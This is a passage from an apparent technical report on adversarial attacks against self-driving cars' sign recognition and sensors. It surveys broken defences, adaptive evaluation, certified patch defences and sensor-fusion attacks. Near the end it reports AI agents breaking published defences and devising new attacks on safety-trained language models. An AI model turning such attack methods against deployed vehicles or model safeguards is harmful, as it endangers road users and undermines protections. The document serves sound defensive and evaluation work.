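independent trials when it comes to estimating the error rate. With ρ = 0.1, the 600 approaches are worth about ten trials, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. Millions of miles without trouble say even less about a new attack if none of those miles went past it.

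Real cars will not all react alike to an altered sign, because their cameras sit at different heights, the light changes during the day, and some cars have newer software or cameras. McAfee tested one car whose newer camera read the altered sign correctly. Counting versions of the recogniser would make more sense than counting cars when judging how much evidence a fleet provides.

A maker could try to reduce the dependence by giving each car two recognisers with different training data and designs. Bloomfield and Rushby think that such diversity generally improves reliability, but that there is no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently. Both may fail on scenes that are hard to interpret. Posters designed to fool one detector can also fool another, which gives a maker even less reason to estimate how often both recognisers fail by multiplying their two small failure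 rates.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Engineers judge a risk by whether it is within a set limit or by whether the maker has put enough effort into reducing it. As an example of a limit, Dong and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They expect that many learned systems will have to perform at least as well as the average human. The British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a test of effort, under which the maker must keep reducing the risk until the effort of further measures would be out of proportion to their benefit.

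A safety case needs to show both that the risk is within the acceptable limit and that the maker has made every reasonable improvement. A recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be far too dangerous for a driverless car. A recogniser might also meet the limit even though its maker has ignored a cheap improvement.

Attack tests are more useful for the ALARP criterion than for the limit. Each successful attack gives the maker something to fix, and the maker can weigh the cost of the fix against the danger. If a skilled team finds nine working designs in its first week, two in the second and none in the next month, that is a fair reason to think more searching by the same methods would find few more, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. After fixing the car, the maker can't use the same eleven designs to measure how well it resists attack,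 because the engineers have fitted the car to those designs. The maker needs new designs, preferably from people who did not help with the fixes.

The maker can also start from a limit on risk and work backwards to how frequent attacks could be. Suppose that altered signs may cause an injury on no more than one approach in 100 million, and that one error in twenty injures someone. If the best attack always works, the limit is met only if no more than one approach in five million involves that attack. With the average success rate of 6.67%, the threshold would be about one in 330,000, fifteen times as high. This gives the maker a specific threshold to justify, but there are still no incident records to show that real attempts are rarer than that.

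## Do defences inside the model hold against an attacker who knows them?

A maker who cannot show that attacks on signs are rare can try to make them fail. One way is to build a defence into the recogniser, either by training the model differently or by processing each image before it reaches the model. Most published defences of this kind failed once someone designed an attack with the defence in mind. Adversarial training has remained partly effective against such attacks. A few defences are mathematically proven to work, but only against narrow kinds of attack.

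### The record of broken defences

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*. Attackers normally find adversarial examples by following the model's gradient. These defences made the gradient useless to attackers but did not remove the errors it would have led them to.

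Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 50 before the model processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the calculated slope is zero and gives the attacker's search no direction. But images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can look for them by estimating the slope as if there were no rounding.

Other defences changed each image at random, so the slope differed every time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the slope over many random changes, the same idea that had made the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible".

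The new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table gives the share of images that the model still labelled correctly under attack. The defences were tested on different sets of images, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse colour scale plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
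| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding or simplifying the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image closer to typical ones (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |

A model trained adversarially without the coarse colour scale kept about half its accuracy under attack, so adding the scale, as in the first row, had made the model weaker.

Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the newer defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model.

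Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of the 13 defences to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It used a separate detector for each label to reject suspicious images. The designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, but an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier outputs. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected the attack, the accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

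If the 13 defences were a random sample, the earlier calculation for failure rates would imply that at least 79% of such defences can be circumvented. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose them at random, but to illustrate different ideas. However, they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

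Nearly all of these attackers had access to the model's internals and could edit image files directly. An attacker who can only put printed patterns on a roadside sign has a harder job, so a defence that fails in a digital test might still stop some attacks on the road. A maker who wants to claim that protection in a safety case would need road tests by people who know about the defence.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

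Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it was designed after the defence was completely specified. If the defence then changes, attackers have to start again with the new version. They also think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the defended model's design and training method and try inputs on it. Anyone who buys a car that uses the model can try inputs by driving it past signs.

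Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the defence might fail, and built the simplest attack that would test the guess. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, so the researchers attacked those. When an attack failed, they used what they learned to form a better guess. They advise against reusing their attacks as templates, because no single strategy worked against all 13 defences.

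A failed attack may mean that the defence is good or that the attack is bad. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a bad attack:

- It still fails when it may change the image without limit. An attacker who can repaint a whole stop sign can turn it into a speed-limit sign, so a search that fails even then is faulty.
- It does worse with access to the model's internals than without.
- Trying changes at random finds errors that the gradient search missed.

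They also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half the test images, but on different halves. Reporting either attack alone would give the model an accuracy of 50%, although an attacker who can choose between them fools it on every image.

A maker learns much less from tests with fixed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, if a maker added photographs of the published RP2 stickers to the training data, the recogniser might pass every test with those stickers but fail on a new design.

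An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for a safety case. Suppose a reviewer thinks a new defence has a 20% chance of being sound, and that a sound defence would pass any test. If an unsound defence would pass a test with old attacks 90% of the time, passing that test raises the reviewer's confidence to only 22%. If a skilled team with full knowledge of the defence would miss the weakness 10% of the time, passing that team's test raises it to 71%. Judging by the record, designers who test their own defences seem to miss weaknesses far more than 10% of the time.

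### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* is the best-studied defence that has survived adaptive tests. During training, the computer attacks the model and then adjusts it to label the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for

min over *θ* of 𝔼[ max over *δ* of *J*(*h*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with every entry of *δ* between −ε and ε

Here *θ* denotes the model's parameters and 𝔼 the average over the training images *x* with their correct labels *y*. The inner part finds the change *δ* that raises the loss *J* most without altering any colour value by more than ε. The outer part chooses parameters that keep the average loss low even under these worst changes.

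The computer can only approximate the inner maximum, so a model trained against a weak attack may not withstand a stronger one. The coarse colour scale failed for this reason. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a model with ordinary adversarial training, it kept an accuracy of 47%, and they could not disprove its designers' claims.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with a standard set of automated attacks and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and allows an attacker to change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

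| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 model plus MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |

This is progress, but an attacker can still make the best model mislabel about one picture in four. The last row also repeats the older pattern on a small scale. MeanSparse, an extra processing step, seemed to raise the 2024 model's score to 75.28% under the standard attacks, but an attack fitted to MeanSparse lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the score without the step.

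Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from this leaderboard with normally trained models of identical design. The average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The best models lose less, as the table shows, but a sign recogniser, like a CIFAR-100 model, may have to distinguish dozens of similar types.

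Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs can outweigh the benefit of adversarial training if attacks are rare. Suppose normal training gives an error rate of 1% on ordinary signs and 100% on altered ones, and adversarial training gives 2% and 26%. The adversarially trained recogniser then makes fewer errors only if more than about one sign in 75 is altered. A maker might still prefer this recogniser, because an altered sign can fool every passing car of the same model, but the maker would have to justify the additional ordinary errors in the safety case.

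A more basic problem is that these figures are for faint changes spread over the whole picture. A black sticker on a white background changes some colour values by nearly the full 255 steps and leaves the rest of the sign unchanged. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists poor transfer between kinds of attack among the main limits of adversarial training. A maker can train on images with computed stickers instead, but would then need adaptive tests with stickers, because the 73.71% could not support a claim about road signs.

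### Finding and removing the patch

Another type of defence searches each image for an area that stands out, perhaps because it has unusually fine detail or an unusually strong effect on the model's output. It then blanks out that area or fills it in from its surroundings before the image goes to the recogniser.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states that adaptive attacks routinely break defences that have no proof of robustness. Examples include the ten detection methods that failed in 2017 and PixelDefend, which tried to repair the whole image.

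One of the 13 defences from 2020 was a detector that combined two checks. The first added random noise to an image and flagged the image if the model's answer changed much. The second flagged an image if a standard attack needed too many steps to change the answer. The designers hoped that an adversarial example that passed one check would fail the other. Tramèr and colleagues found examples in between that passed both. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered images.

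Most of these experiments used faint changes, and a sticker should be easier to detect. But TSEP-Attack and DiffSign already make their patterns look less suspicious to people, and an attacker who knows how a patch detector works could try to evade it too.

Even a perfect patch detector could not recover what a sticker hides. If a sticker covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, blanking out the sticker in the image leaves an empty red ring, and filling in the gap means guessing the number.

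### A proof against one small patch

*Certified robustness* is a proof that a model's output cannot change under any perturbation within a stated limit. For stickers, the limit is usually the size of one patch, which may go anywhere on the image and have any pattern. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, gives such a proof for any image classifier. It covers each part of the image in turn and compares the classifier's outputs, without needing to find the patch.

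Saxena and colleagues applied it to German traffic signs, assuming a square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. That is 5 × 5 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or about 12 centimetres across if the image shows an area 75 centimetres wide.

They used 36 square masks of 9 × 9 pixels, arranged in an overlapping grid. Neighbouring masks start five pixels apart, so wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The car would then read a sign as follows:

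1. Make 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classify them all. If the answers agree, report that answer.
2. If they disagree, note the majority answer. Take each copy that gave a different answer and add a second mask to it, trying all 36 positions. If the copy's answer stays the same every time, report that answer.
3. If no copy passes this test, report the majority answer.

To certify a test image, the maker takes a clean photograph whose correct label it knows and classifies it under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If every answer is correct, no patch within the limit can make the procedure report a wrong label for that photograph.

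To see why, suppose someone adds a patch to a certified image. One of the 36 masks, say *m*, covers the patch completely. With *m* in place, the altered image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the answer is correct. It stays correct under any second mask, because the maker has already checked all those pairs.

If all 36 copies give the same label in the first step, that label is correct, because the copy under *m* gives the correct label. If they disagree, a copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second step, because one of the second masks applied to it is *m*, which covers the patch and restores the correct label. The second step can therefore report only the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the copy under *m* differs from it and passes the second step. If the majority label is correct, every copy that differs from it is wrong and fails the second step,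 so the third step reports the majority label.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker designed the patch or what the attacker knows. Even an attacker with a full description of the defence and unlimited computing power cannot break the guarantee on a certified image, provided the patch stays within the limit.

Saxena and colleagues could certify almost no images with normally trained classifiers. On the smaller of their two networks, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the image, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. Speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test was certified.

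Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. They left the defence itself unchanged, so the proof still holds.

| | Small network, normal training | Small network, masked training | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
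| Clean images, with defence | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Images with a computed patch, with defence | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

In the last column, 60.0% is the share of test images on which no patch of the stated size can cause an error. The 85.7% is the accuracy under one attack, which placed a patch at a random position and targeted the classifier without its defence. An attacker who adapts to the defence could push the accuracy below 85.7%, but never below 60.0%. This lower limit is a considerable advantage, because most attack tests give only an upper limit on how well a recogniser resists.

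The percentages come from 2,000 digital images and one training run per network, so they could shift in a larger test. The defence also takes a lot of computing. At 30 frames per second, a car that had to check all 666 versions of one sign in every frame would run its classifier almost 20,000 times a second. If the first 36 answers always agreed, that would fall to about 1,100.

### What the certificate covers

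A maker could use this result to support a sub-claim such as "no single patch covering up to 2.4% of the image can change the reported type of 60% of the signs in our test set". Attack tests alone cannot support a claim this precise. But 60% is well short of Paterson and colleagues' example requirement of correct detection in 95% of frames. It is also an average over 43 types of sign. If most of the uncertified images show speed limit signs, the certificate provides little assurance for a car whose cruise control follows those signs.

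The proof applies to individual photographs whose correct labels the maker knows. To extend the 60% figure to signs on the road, the maker has to argue that the test photographs are representative of those signs, so part of the claim is still statistical. Making this argument is easier than estimating how often people attack signs, because clean signs do not change in response to the defence.

Many of the attacks described earlier fall outside the limit:

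| Attack | Does one small square patch cover it? |
|---|---|
| A two-inch strip of tape on a digit | Probably |
| Several stickers spread across the sign | No |
| A pattern around the rim | No |
| A poster over the whole sign | No |
| Projected light or coloured stripes | No |
| A phantom sign on a billboard | No, because there is no genuine sign to read |

Gupta and Passerone also describe research on shadows that affect how road signs are classified. A shadow can easily cover more than 2.4% of a sign.

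A maker can raise the limit on patch size, but larger patches need larger masks. A patch covering about 10% of the image would be 10 × 10 pixels and would need 14 × 14 masks at the same spacing. Two of those masks could hide 38% of the image, so fewer images would pass. To defend against two separate patches in the same way, the maker would have to check combinations of up to four masks, or about 67,000 versions of each image instead of 666.

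DorPatch, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, exploits the assumption that there is only one compact patch. It spreads its pattern over separate areas of the image and is designed to keep working when masks cover some of them. The model can then give every masked copy the same wrong label, so PatchCleanser's check appears to certify the error. The proof is still valid because it applies only to patterns that a single mask can cover. But a car cannot determine whether the sign in front of it meets that condition. If its software treats matching labels as a guarantee, it may give a false reading more weight than it would have without the defence.

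Attacks on certified defences predate DorPatch. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites one, Shadow Attack, as a warning against assuming that certified defences are immune to adaptive attackers.

The certificate also covers only classification, so Lu and colleagues' objection to attacks tested on cropped signs applies to this defence too. If a hiding attack stops the detector from finding the sign, the classifier never receives it. A maker would need a separate proof for the detector, or other evidence that it finds altered signs.

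Proofs also exist for faint changes across the whole image, but they come with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench lists a 2020 model with provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary accuracy of 44.73%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and practical robustness.

### When AI agents adapt the attack

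Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues insisted that such attacks could not be automated and always had to be fitted to the defence by hand. They pointed to AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, which only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely.

Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped to test whether AI agents could do the work. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, gives an agent the code of a published defence and 1,000 images to alter within a set limit. In this first version, an attack counted as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as exercises for students. The results below come from the first version and from the final one, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues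 (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The surviving defences were not necessarily strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 programs into a form it could attack, obtained a usable gradient for 22 of those, and broke 11. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Hamon and Junklewitz had similar trouble with faulty research code when they reproduced the GRAPHITE stickers by hand.

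Carlini and colleagues report that the attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At the lowest price, trying all 51 real defences cost about $26, or a little over $4 for each one broken. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since then, so the shares shown are probably too low for today's agents.

More recent agents have also invented attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code and Codex started from a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Their best method, developed on unrelated models, had a 100% success rate against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences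 for language models too. Both papers concern text, not images, but the *Claudini* results suggest that adaptation does not always need a human expert.

*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems reasonable for a car maker, since the search costs little and the maker can give the agents its own working code, which removes the obstacle that stopped many of them in 2025. If the agents fail to break the defence, skilled people should still try, because an agent may stop for reasons unrelated to the defence.

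How easily an attack can be adapted also affects the security rating. In the earlier TARA example, usable code online cut the difficulty score of computed stickers from 23 points to 4. An agent that could fit an attack to a new defence within a week would have much the same effect. The attacker would still have to print the stickers and try them on a real car, and neither benchmark covered those steps.

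## Do maps, other sensors and monitors limit the harm?

A misread sign causes a crash only if the car acts on the error and nothing else prevents it. Because no defence inside the recogniser reliably stops an attacker who knows about that defence, a safety case also has to rely on the rest of the vehicle. Maps, other sensors and collision avoidance each help against different attacks, but some of them make needless braking more likely.

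### A map that already holds the sign

If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when stickers hide the sign from its camera. The car can also use the map to detect a phantom sign, such as a 5 km/h limit in the middle of a motorway, because the map will not show it. Both uses depend on the map being current and the car locating itself correctly.

The maker has to decide what the car does when the map and the camera disagree:

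| Rule | Stickers hide a mapped stop sign | A poster creates a phantom stop sign | Roadworks add a real stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a sign that either source reports | Car stops | Car brakes needlessly | Car stops |
| Obey only signs that both sources report | Car drives on | Car ignores the poster | Car drives on |
| Obey the map alone | Car stops | Car ignores the poster | Car drives on |

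No rule gets all three cases right. In the last two columns, the camera detects a stop sign and the map shows none, so these two sources alone cannot distinguish a poster from roadworks. For stop signs in a city, the first rule seems best, because a needless stop is usually less dangerous than failing to stop at a junction. On a motorway, the needless stop is probably more dangerous. If nobody has updated the map, the first and third rules also make the car stop for a sign that the highway authority removed months ago.

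Cars can help keep a map current by reporting the signs they pass. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of false signs hidden in printed advertisements, proposes a shared database of this kind. Ismail describes a similar feature at the supplier Mobileye, which gives less weight to a sign if it appears to be new and other cars, including those with human drivers, have not followed it. This should work well against posters that fool machines but not people. It works less well for the first cars to pass a new sign, and human drivers also ignore some genuine speed limits.

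An attacker could also send the database false reports. People have already created phantom traffic jams on navigation services by inventing vehicles that report being stuck, according to the programme of a vehicle security conference, USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). A sign database built from cars' reports would need protection against similar attacks.

Attackers can also target the car's estimate of its own position. *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes how cars combine satellite positioning with motion sensors and maps, and how false satellite signals can corrupt the resulting estimate. An error of 30 metres could make the car appear to be on a parallel road with a different speed limit.

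### Checks on position and context

A plausibility check compares a reported sign with what engineers know about real signs, such as their height, their size and the kinds of road they stand on. A stop sign moving along the pavement on a pedestrian's T-shirt would fail. But the check works only if the attacker has chosen an implausible place, so a poster at normal height beside a junction would pass. It also can't detect a hiding attack, because the recogniser has reported no sign to check.

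A depth sensor can reject a flat picture of a sign on a billboard. *bAdvertisement* points out that an attacker could defeat this by putting up a solid counterfeit sign. It also suggests printing a QR code on every genuine sign and having cars ignore signs without one. Highway authorities would have to replace or relabel all their signs first, and an attacker could then make cars ignore a real sign by covering its code.

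Some evidence on plausibility checks comes from radio warnings, which cars can send to one another when they brake hard. USENIX describes MIRAGE, a detector for fake warnings. Its designers at Purdue University found that general plausibility checks raised false alarms in normal driving and missed invented cars that moved in a physically consistent way. MIRAGE runs its checks only when a hard-braking warning arrives. In simulation, it detected 88.3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. It also limits how hard the car brakes, even for fake warnings it misses. Similarly, a carmaker could have the car slow gently for a stop sign that no other source confirms.

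### Two channels and one sticker

Suppose a car has two *channels* for detecting stop signs, each with its own sensor and software, and each misses 10% of altered signs. The chance that both miss the same sign is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

If the failures are independent, B misses 10% of the signs that A misses, so both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the 10% miss rate:

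| Correlation ρ | B's miss rate on signs that A misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, every sticker that fools A also fools B, so the second channel adds no protection. A maker who measured only the two separate rates and multiplied them would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of ten.

Even if two channels fail independently, they give limited protection against an attacker who can test designs first. Suppose each design either always fools a channel or never does. If one design in ten fools a single channel, an attacker has a 95% chance of finding one that works after trying about 30. If one in ten also fools a second, independent channel, one in 100 fools both, and the attacker needs to try about 300. That is still far fewer than the roughly 1,500 designs that Morgulis and colleagues screened on a television.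 An attacker who computes the pattern against both channels at once may need far fewer tries.

Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do. Stickers change the colours of a sign but hardly change its shape, which lidar measures with laser pulses. So lidar can confirm that there is a plate beside the road but not whether the number on it is 30 or 80, and radar has the same limitation. A car may have only its cameras and its map to check the type of sign.

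### Attacks on combined sensors

Other sensors are more useful for detecting obstacles, which matters once a car has missed a sign. *Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the car's surroundings. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain that fusion works as a defence on the assumption that at least one sensor is unaffected by the attack, so the software can rely on it.

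They then showed that a single object can violate that assumption. They adjusted the shape of a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone until neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected it. The changes made the cone look slightly worn or broken. They had full knowledge of the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time with several types of object. Objects computed for one fusion algorithm evaded another about 75% of the time.

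In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is less complete. A vehicle-mounted lidar missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested the camera and lidar together only at miniature scale, where both missed the object from 85–90% of positions.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that combining camera and lidar data stops some lidar attacks. An attacker can create false lidar points by firing laser pulses at the sensor, but fusion software can filter out points that match nothing in the camera image. The study's *frustum attack* avoids this filter by placing the false points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. Because a camera measures direction much better than distance, its image still appears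 to agree with the lidar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the attack compromised all eight perception algorithms it was tried on, with and without fusion. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that three specialised defences failed to detect it. The survey also reports that researchers in 2024 used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

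Fusion can also fail when only one sensor is under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded driving data to test five fusion models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. Sound waves can blur a camera's images by disturbing its stabiliser. Strong vertical blur of this kind lowered the average precision of both object detectors by about a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by only about 3%. The same type of blur multiplied the average error of one distance model by five.

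Zhou and colleagues explain that camera-radar detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the software may therefore discard the radar points from that car. A safety case for such a design would be wrong to count camera and radar as two independent channels, because the radar channel depends on the camera.

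A thermal camera does not solve the problem either. In *The Heat is On*, attacks on thermal cameras reduced average precision by 50% in pedestrian detection and by 45% in models that combined thermal and ordinary images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks created false obstacles with a 91% success rate.

These studies mostly concern obstacles on the road, and many of their results come from simulations or recorded data. Khan and colleagues found few studies that attack sensor fusion. The evidence shows that having several sensors does not guarantee that a car is safe from manipulation, but it does not give a failure rate for any production car.

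### False distances and shifted views

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same spot in the images from two lenses. If the lenses are *b* metres apart, the focal length is *f* pixels and the spot shifts by *d* pixels between the images, then

distance = *f* × *b* / *d*

Repeated stripes make the stereo match ambiguous. Suppose the focal length *f* is 700 pixels, the baseline *b* is 0.12 metres and the obstacle is 10 metres away, so the correct shift is 8.4 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 4.4 and 12.4 pixels match equally well, giving distances of about 19 and 7 metres.

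Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace this error to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, and used simple repeating patterns to control it. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular automated driving system. In simulation, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

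Existing defences failed against the attack. *DepthVanish* (2025), an earlier study of stereo attacks, had suggested combining stereo with lidar and other ways of estimating depth. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' targets included a model that combines stereo and lidar, and the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models they tested. This is some reason to doubt that adding lidar is enough, although a system that kept the lidar estimate separate might do better.

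The researchers propose a defence that uses similarity scores to recognise ambiguous matches and suppress the resulting errors. The defence addresses the cause instead of adding training examples, but it would still need adaptive tests. The weakness also matters without an attacker, because a striped fence can produce the same error.

Another attack redirects a sensor's view. In a VehicleSec '26 paper, researchers at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and lidars with a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. On a research vehicle, a 20-degree shift disrupted lane detection and lidar-based tracking of the car's movement, which could lead the car into the oncoming lane.

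The film only slightly affected object detectors' confidence, even though objects appeared in the wrong place. A monitor that checks only confidence would probably miss the attack. At 20 metres, a 20-degree shift moves a sign about 7 metres to the side, far beyond the 1.2-metre error allowed in Paterson and colleagues' example. A plausibility check might therefore reject a genuine sign.

Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car's sensor to apply the film, though anyone can reach the sensor from outside. The film affects only that car, unlike stickers on a sign. An operator could look for it in a daily inspection, and the researchers propose checks for the optical traces it leaves and for scenes that do not make sense.

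### Two camera views of the same sign

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a defence for signs and traffic lights that uses a mid-range camera with a 50-degree view and a long-range camera with a 25-degree view. The software simplifies both images, classifies them, keeps the classification with the higher confidence, and takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames.

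The share of disturbed images that the system misclassified fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. The disturbances included rain and glare as well as computed changes. Joshi and colleagues also tried attacks designed against the defence, which raised the share to 26.4%, reversing about 43% of the improvement. They report this result among the study's limitations instead of its main results. The physical tests covered only 15 cases, which the researchers consider too few for statistical significance.

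The second camera also helps less than the independence example might suggest, because the software does not require the cameras to agree. If each camera were independently fooled by 10% of altered signs, and a fooled camera were always the more certain one, the system would accept a wrong answer for 19% of signs (1 − 0.9²), rather than the 1% expected if both had to be fooled. The vote over frames was the largest single improvement, but it covers only about a fifth of a second, which is long enough to remove a flash of glare, while a sticker stays in view for longer.

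The system scored only 38.2% average precision on construction zones and temporary construction signs. These are also the least likely to be on a map, so the two measures can fail in the same place.

### Slowing down when in doubt

A runtime monitor, like the guards in Bloomfield and colleagues' template, can slow the car when a sign looks unusual or when the camera and map disagree about it. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of such monitors, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors, because attackers design these inputs to make the model wrong with high confidence. The survey recommends monitors built specifically for attacks.

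If attacks are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose one sign in a million is altered, and a monitor flags 90% of altered signs and 1% of ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in 11,000 would involve an altered sign. A car that passes 50 signs a day would slow needlessly about once every two days. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce these false alarms but also make it easier to evade.

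The response therefore has to be mild enough for the car to make it often. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system whose simple laser sensor cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. Stopping for every object would be too conservative. For a doubtful sign, the car could lift off the accelerator and approach the next junction as if it had no right of way. This would delay the car by a few seconds, and would also help if somebody had removed the sign.

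Someone could trigger the monitor on purpose to delay robotaxis, so the maker also has to show that slowing gently at the wrong moment does not cause an unreasonable risk.

### Avoiding a collision without the sign

Ismail writes that if someone obscures a stop sign, a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake hard to avoid a crash. This is probably the most useful protection against a hidden stop sign, because the car can still detect crossing vehicles despite stickers on the sign. It works only if those vehicles come into view early enough for the car to brake.

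At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. If a lorry on the side road is also travelling at 50 km/h and would reach the crossing point at the same time, the car must detect it while both are still at least 23 metres from that point. The car cannot do this if a building or hedge blocks the view, and junctions with poor visibility are among the places where a stop sign matters most.

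Emergency braking can fail even when the obstacle is in plain view. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and they note that a car that does stop may still be hit from behind. The 60% figure predates 2021, and a driverless car should do better than a driver-assistance system. But the maker would have to measure how much better at junctions where the car does not expect to stop.

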